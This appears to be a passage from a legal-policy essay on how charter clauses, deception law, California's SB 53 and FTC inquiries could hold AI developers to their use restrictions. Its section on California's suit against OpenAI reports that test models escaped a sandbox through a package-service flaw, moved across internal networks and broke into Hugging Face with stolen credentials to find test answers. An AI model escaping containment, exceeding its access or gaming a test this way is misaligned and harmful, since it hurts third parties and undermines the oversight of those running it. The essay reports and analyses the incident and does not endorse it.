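The company could not amend the provision without outsiders knowing, because an amendment would need public notice, the Guardian's consent and a filing with the state. Google, by contrast, deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance without warning. Directors could still secretly grant an exception, but the chief executive would then have to disclose it or sign a false certificate.

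The clause depends almost entirely on paragraph 3 for detecting breaches. Anthropic could not have supplied Claude Gov under the clause on the terms that applied in early 2026, because neither Anthropic nor any outside auditor could see the prompts. Even an auditor with full access might miss rare breaches, as the sampling calculations for the audit of a surveillance red line showed. The certificate therefore has to state how much government use the auditor could check.

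After a breach, the Guardian could ask a Delaware court to order the company to stop. The court couldn't delete a model from the Pentagon's own network or undo what an agency had learned. A drafter could add a financial penalty, but it would have to exceed the profit from the forbidden contract because some breaches would go undiscovered.

### Objections to writing restrictions into a charter

The clause would forbid some searches that most people want. Suppose police are looking for a kidnapped child and ask a model to search footage from a railway station. The model would have to analyse thousands of passengers' faces without their consent, which the clause forbids, and the 90 days' notice required for a waiver is too long to help the child. The Guardian could be allowed to approve an emergency use within hours, provided the approval expired after a week and the company published it soon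 afterwards. But the Guardian would then need staff on call and perhaps security clearances. The Pentagon's objection to a vendor's veto would also apply more strongly to the Guardian, which is unelected and doesn't make the product.

This is a good reason to keep charter clauses few and narrow. A usage policy may contain dozens of rules that need regular correction, and a developer that put them all in its charter would soon need frequent waivers. Red lines are different because the developer has already said it won't waive them for anyone. If it finds the charter too rigid for such a rule, outsiders may reasonably doubt its promise.

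Lawyers could argue at length over the meaning of "single out" and "consent". The 1,000-person threshold is clear but arbitrary, and an agency could analyse 999 people without breaking the rule. A drafter can reduce vagueness by accepting more rigidity, but can't eliminate both. Even so, a judge could apply the sample definition to most real contracts, whereas it is hard to imagine a judge using "the long-term benefit of humanity" to forbid any of them.

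The most serious weakness is that insiders would still do most of the enforcing. The people under surveillance have no shares or votes. The Guardian is supposed to act for them, but the company's founders would presumably choose its first members, and Magnum's new rules for Ben & Jerry's show how an owner can later change who is eligible. The charter should therefore fix the qualifications for membership, reserve some seats for civil liberties groups, and require the company to pay the Guardian a large endowment at the start, so it never has to ask for money.

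A developer could also make the same promise to a state attorney general, as OpenAI did with its mission. An attorney general can sue without owning shares and has the legal power to demand documents. But priorities change after elections, and a state may be reluctant to enforce a surveillance ban against its own police. Such an agreement would therefore work better alongside the Guardian than as a replacement for it.

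## California's suit against OpenAI and liability for public statements

Putting a use restriction in a charter is voluntary, but deception law covers a developer's public statements whether or not the developer agrees to it. A government can sue a company for misleading people about its conduct even if the conduct was legal. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI partly on this basis, over the company's claims about safe testing. Much of the suit's reasoning would also apply to a developer that secretly broke a red line, though the suit isn't about use restrictions.

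### What a plaintiff has to show

Someone who sues over a misleading promise generally needs:

1. a statement definite enough to be false;
2. an audience that the statement was likely to mislead;
3. proof that the company's conduct differed from the statement;
4. a legal right to sue.

Many corporate promises are too vague to meet the first requirement. It is hard to prove, for example, that a company is not "committed to human rights". Promises about the future are also harder to challenge than claims about the present, because a company may honestly change its mind. Google was probably sincere when it made its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance, and it withdrew the pledge before it agreed to the Pentagon's classified work. A deception claim would have been much stronger if Google had left the pledge on its website while breaking it.

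### Nike's statements about its factories

The best-known American precedent concerns Nike's statements about working conditions. From October 1996, news reports alleged that the workers who made its shoes and clothes, mostly young women employed by subcontractors in China, Vietnam and Indonesia, were abused, illegally underpaid and exposed to toxic chemicals. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said that the workers were protected from abuse, earned on average double the local minimum wage and worked in conditions that met local safety laws. It also bought full-page advertisements to publicise a report it had commissioned from a former US ambassador, who had found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions.

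Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued Nike under the state's false advertising law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under both laws, a plaintiff only has to show that "members of the public are likely to be deceived", so Kasky did not need to find a customer who had believed Nike. Nike argued that the First Amendment fully protected its statements because they were part of a public debate, and two lower courts agreed.

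In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), the California Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by four votes to three. The majority held that Nike's statements were commercial speech, which states may ban if it is false or misleading. It considered the speaker, the audience and the content. The speaker, Nike, sold shoes. Its audience included universities, which were major customers, and Kasky alleged that the press releases were also meant to reach shoppers. One letter from a Nike director encouraged people to remember during "the shopping season" that Nike led the industry in improving factory conditions. The statements described Nike's own business, so Nike could check them. Nike's opinions on globalisation remained fully protected.

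The majority assumed for the sake of argument that Kasky's allegations were true, and no court ruled on whether they were. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it, and the parties settled. The precedent establishes that a company can face a deception suit over its human rights claims, but not how a plaintiff would prove the deception.

Anyone acting for the general public could bring such a case at the time. Critics of the ruling objected that this included a plaintiff "who suffers no damages", as FindLaw's *California's “Creeping Commercial Speech”* put it. California's voters changed the rule in 2004, and a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property. Public prosecutors don't need to show such a loss, so a suit over a developer crossing its own red line would most likely come from the state.

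### English cases on parent companies

Deception law mainly protects the people a company was trying to persuade, such as its customers. The woman whose phone records the detective uploaded was not a potential customer of Anthropic. Negligence law is more promising for people like her, because liability depends on whether the company owed a duty of care to the person who was harmed.

The UK Supreme Court considered how a company's public commitments affect that duty in *Lungowe v Vedanta* (2019), brought by Zambian villagers who blamed a copper mine for polluting their water, and *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), brought by Nigerian communities affected by oil spills. Both groups sued the British parent company as well as the local subsidiary that ran the operations. Theil, Kennedy and Holroyde (2022), in *Do companies’ stated human rights commitments play any role*, explain that a parent's duty depends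 largely on how much control and responsibility it takes over the subsidiary's work. Published group policies can be evidence of this. The court also accepted that a parent could become responsible by publicly claiming to supervise its subsidiaries and then failing to do so.

Theil and colleagues work for Leigh Day, the law firm that brought both cases, and have an interest in a broad reading of them. The court decided only that the claims were arguable and could go ahead in England. It did not find that either parent company had been negligent.

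The reasoning could matter to a developer that publicly claims to monitor every police customer for illegal tracking but does no monitoring. A person the police tracked might argue that the developer had taken on a duty to protect her. Her case would be harder than the Zambian villagers', since a parent company usually has far more control over a subsidiary than a developer has over a police department. She would also have to discover that the police had used the model to track her.

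### The attack on Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test OpenAI was running in July 2026 to measure how well its models could hack. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally stop cyberattacks and confined the models to a "sandbox", an isolated system whose only outside connection was through a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into it using stolen credentials and other methods.

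California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. The company found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco on 16 November, about a year after OpenAI made its safety commitments to the state. The complaint names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls.

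The complaint makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. This claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so a victory on it alone would add little to the law on corporate promises. The second, under the Unfair Competition Law, includes the deception claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. He says OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of an escape in the weeks before the attack and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI had not set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework,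 its published plan for managing severe risks.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 such incidents publicly. The gap alone would not prove deception. OpenAI might have been investigating some of the other incidents or considered them minor, and it was still adding to the public list in September, when *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported its latest disclosures. The gap would matter more if OpenAI had implied that its list was complete, or had described its sandboxes as secure when it knew of dozens of escapes.

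California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends mostly on how a judge counts violations. For one false sentence on a website, the two defendants would owe $5,000 between them if it counted as a single violation, or $5 billion if it counted once for each of a million Californian customers who might have read it.

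OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. If other labs have lost control of their agents too, it may be unfair to treat OpenAI as unusually reckless, but that doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI described its safeguards inaccurately. OpenAI might better answer that charge by arguing that its statements were unlikely to influence customers, because few people choose a chatbot based on how its developer tests unreleased models.

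OpenAI has not yet had to answer these allegations at trial. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and says he received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted documents, but Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

### What would carry over to a broken red line

California's suit concerns how OpenAI tested its models, not what it let customers do with them. A case about a stated red line would use the same kind of argument, and it might be easier to show that the statement was commercial. The *Kasky* majority treated a statement as commercial if it was likely to influence what people buy, and people do seem to choose AI products partly because of red lines. Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store after OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement.

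The main difficulty is finding a false statement. If a detective uses Claude to track a woman without her consent, the detective has broken Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic's claim that its policy forbids this is still true. The invented statements below show how much the wording of a statement affects whether it is false.

| Public statement | What would make it false or misleading | Evidence needed |
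|---|---|---|
| "We take human rights seriously" | Almost nothing | None would be enough |
| "Our policy forbids mass surveillance" | A secret exception for a customer | Contracts and records of exceptions |
| "We will never permit mass surveillance" | No intention of keeping the promise, or repeating it after granting an exception | Internal messages, dated contracts |
| "Our filters run on every government deployment" | One deployment without them | Technical records |

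Some of OpenAI's claims about its Pentagon agreement are specific enough to test, such as its claim to have "full discretion" over its safety stack. That claim would be hard to defend if a signed contract let the Pentagon switch off the filters.

The next obstacle would be getting the contract. Bonta could demand information that ordinary outsiders can't, which is how he got the figure of more than 80 incidents. He would have much more trouble getting a classified contract, because the developer might be legally barred from handing it over and the federal government could resist a state's demand. Deception law therefore works better for a developer's promises about police departments and private companies than for its promises about the Pentagon.

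Private plaintiffs have fewer options. A customer who bought a subscription because the company falsely claimed to have a red line might have lost money. Once Anthropic lists its shares, investors could sue over false statements that cost them money. In September 2026 a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If the nonprofit relies on the Unfair Competition Law, it will have to show a loss of its own.

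### What SB 53 requires

General deception law applies only if a company has said something. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to disclose certain information and penalises some false statements. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, and have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

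A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Google had no such duty when it deleted its ban on surveillance.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption protects honest mistakes, but it could also protect a company that avoided looking for problems. For example, a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to report no breaches after checking only a small part of the logs.

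Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, amendments cut this maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. Even the maximum fine is small compared with a $200 million Pentagon contract, and some breaches would go undiscovered, so bad publicity would probably deter a developer more than the fine would.

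Use restrictions mostly fall outside SB 53. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with biological or similar weapons, committing cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Mass surveillance may not meet this definition because it may not physically injure anyone. An autonomous weapon could meet it, but the law excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

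| Rule in SB 53 | Effect on a surveillance or weapons restriction |
|---|---|
| List "generally applicable restrictions" on use when releasing a model | The developer must publish the restriction, but need not list exceptions for particular customers |
| Comply with the published framework | Usually none, because frameworks deal with catastrophic risk |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk or the framework | Usually none |
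| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | None unless the breach leads to physical harm or another listed incident |

A developer could try to close the gap by writing its red lines into its framework and promising to comply with them. A court might still decide that a ban on surveillance isn't legally part of a framework about catastrophic risk. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so the Pentagon could exempt a particular disclosure from the law by negotiating a conflicting clause.

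SB 53 has gaps even within its main subject. According to KQED, it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because the attack caused no physical injury or catastrophic harm and arose during a safety evaluation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED he still considered it strong but thought the work was unfinished. Bonta's main claims rely on older, more general laws.

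### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

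Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's defence that its framework required those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it and relied on indirect ones. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

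Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Either way, a developer benefits if it can write a rule, interpret it, and publish the interpretation on the day it releases the model that might break the rule. A court wouldn't have to accept the developer's reading, but an unclear rule would help the developer argue that its statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

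### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, is also investigating AI developers. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Axios reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Investigators could use the marketing materials and incident records to compare what the companies promised with what they did. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

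The inquiry hasn't produced any public findings of deception, and the reports don't mention use restrictions. The FTC could examine a false claim about a red line, but it would be an awkward enforcer of limits on military use because it belongs to the same federal government whose defence department punished Anthropic for insisting on two such limits. A state attorney general is more independent of the Pentagon but less likely to see its contracts.

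### Whether liability makes companies promise less

Liability for false statements may lead companies to say less. Justice Ming Chin, dissenting in *Kasky*, objected that Nike's critics could make factual mistakes with full constitutional protection, while Nike risked a lawsuit for any mistake in its reply. A cautious company might stop answering its critics. An AI developer's lawyers might replace "we will never allow mass surveillance" with "we aim to prevent inappropriate surveillance", which almost no evidence could disprove.

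This would be a real loss if careful companies withdrew useful promises for fear of an honest mistake. But liability can also make the remaining promises more informative. In the earlier invented example, 95 sincere developers and 90 indifferent ones published a ban, so a ban was almost no evidence of sincerity. Suppose the risk of a lawsuit leads some of them to choose vague wording:

| | Sincere developers | Indifferent developers | Chance that a developer in this group is sincere |
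|---|---|---|---|
| Specific ban | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Vague ban | 15 | 60 | 20% |
| No ban | 5 | 10 | 33% |

An outsider who treats every ban alike is still only 51 percent confident. An outsider who reads the wording carefully learns much more, because a specific promise is now risky for a company that doesn't intend to keep it. This benefit disappears if lawsuits are so unpredictable that sincere developers also switch to vague wording. A good-faith exemption helps prevent that.

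Mandatory disclosure is the usual answer to companies that would rather stay silent. The Future of Life Institute found some evidence that it works, as five leading developers published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Under SB 53, a large developer can't avoid liability by publishing no framework, but it still chooses most of what the framework promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, described the law as setting a low floor, under which a company adopts "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and must then be honest about it.

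A duty to publish therefore prevents silence much better than it prevents vagueness. To prevent vague answers, a law would have to make developers answer narrow questions, such as whether any customer had an exception. A false "no" would be much easier to prove than a breach of a promise to act responsibly. Discovering that the answer was false would still take an insider, an investigator with a subpoena, or the kind of auditor that some researchers want the law to require.
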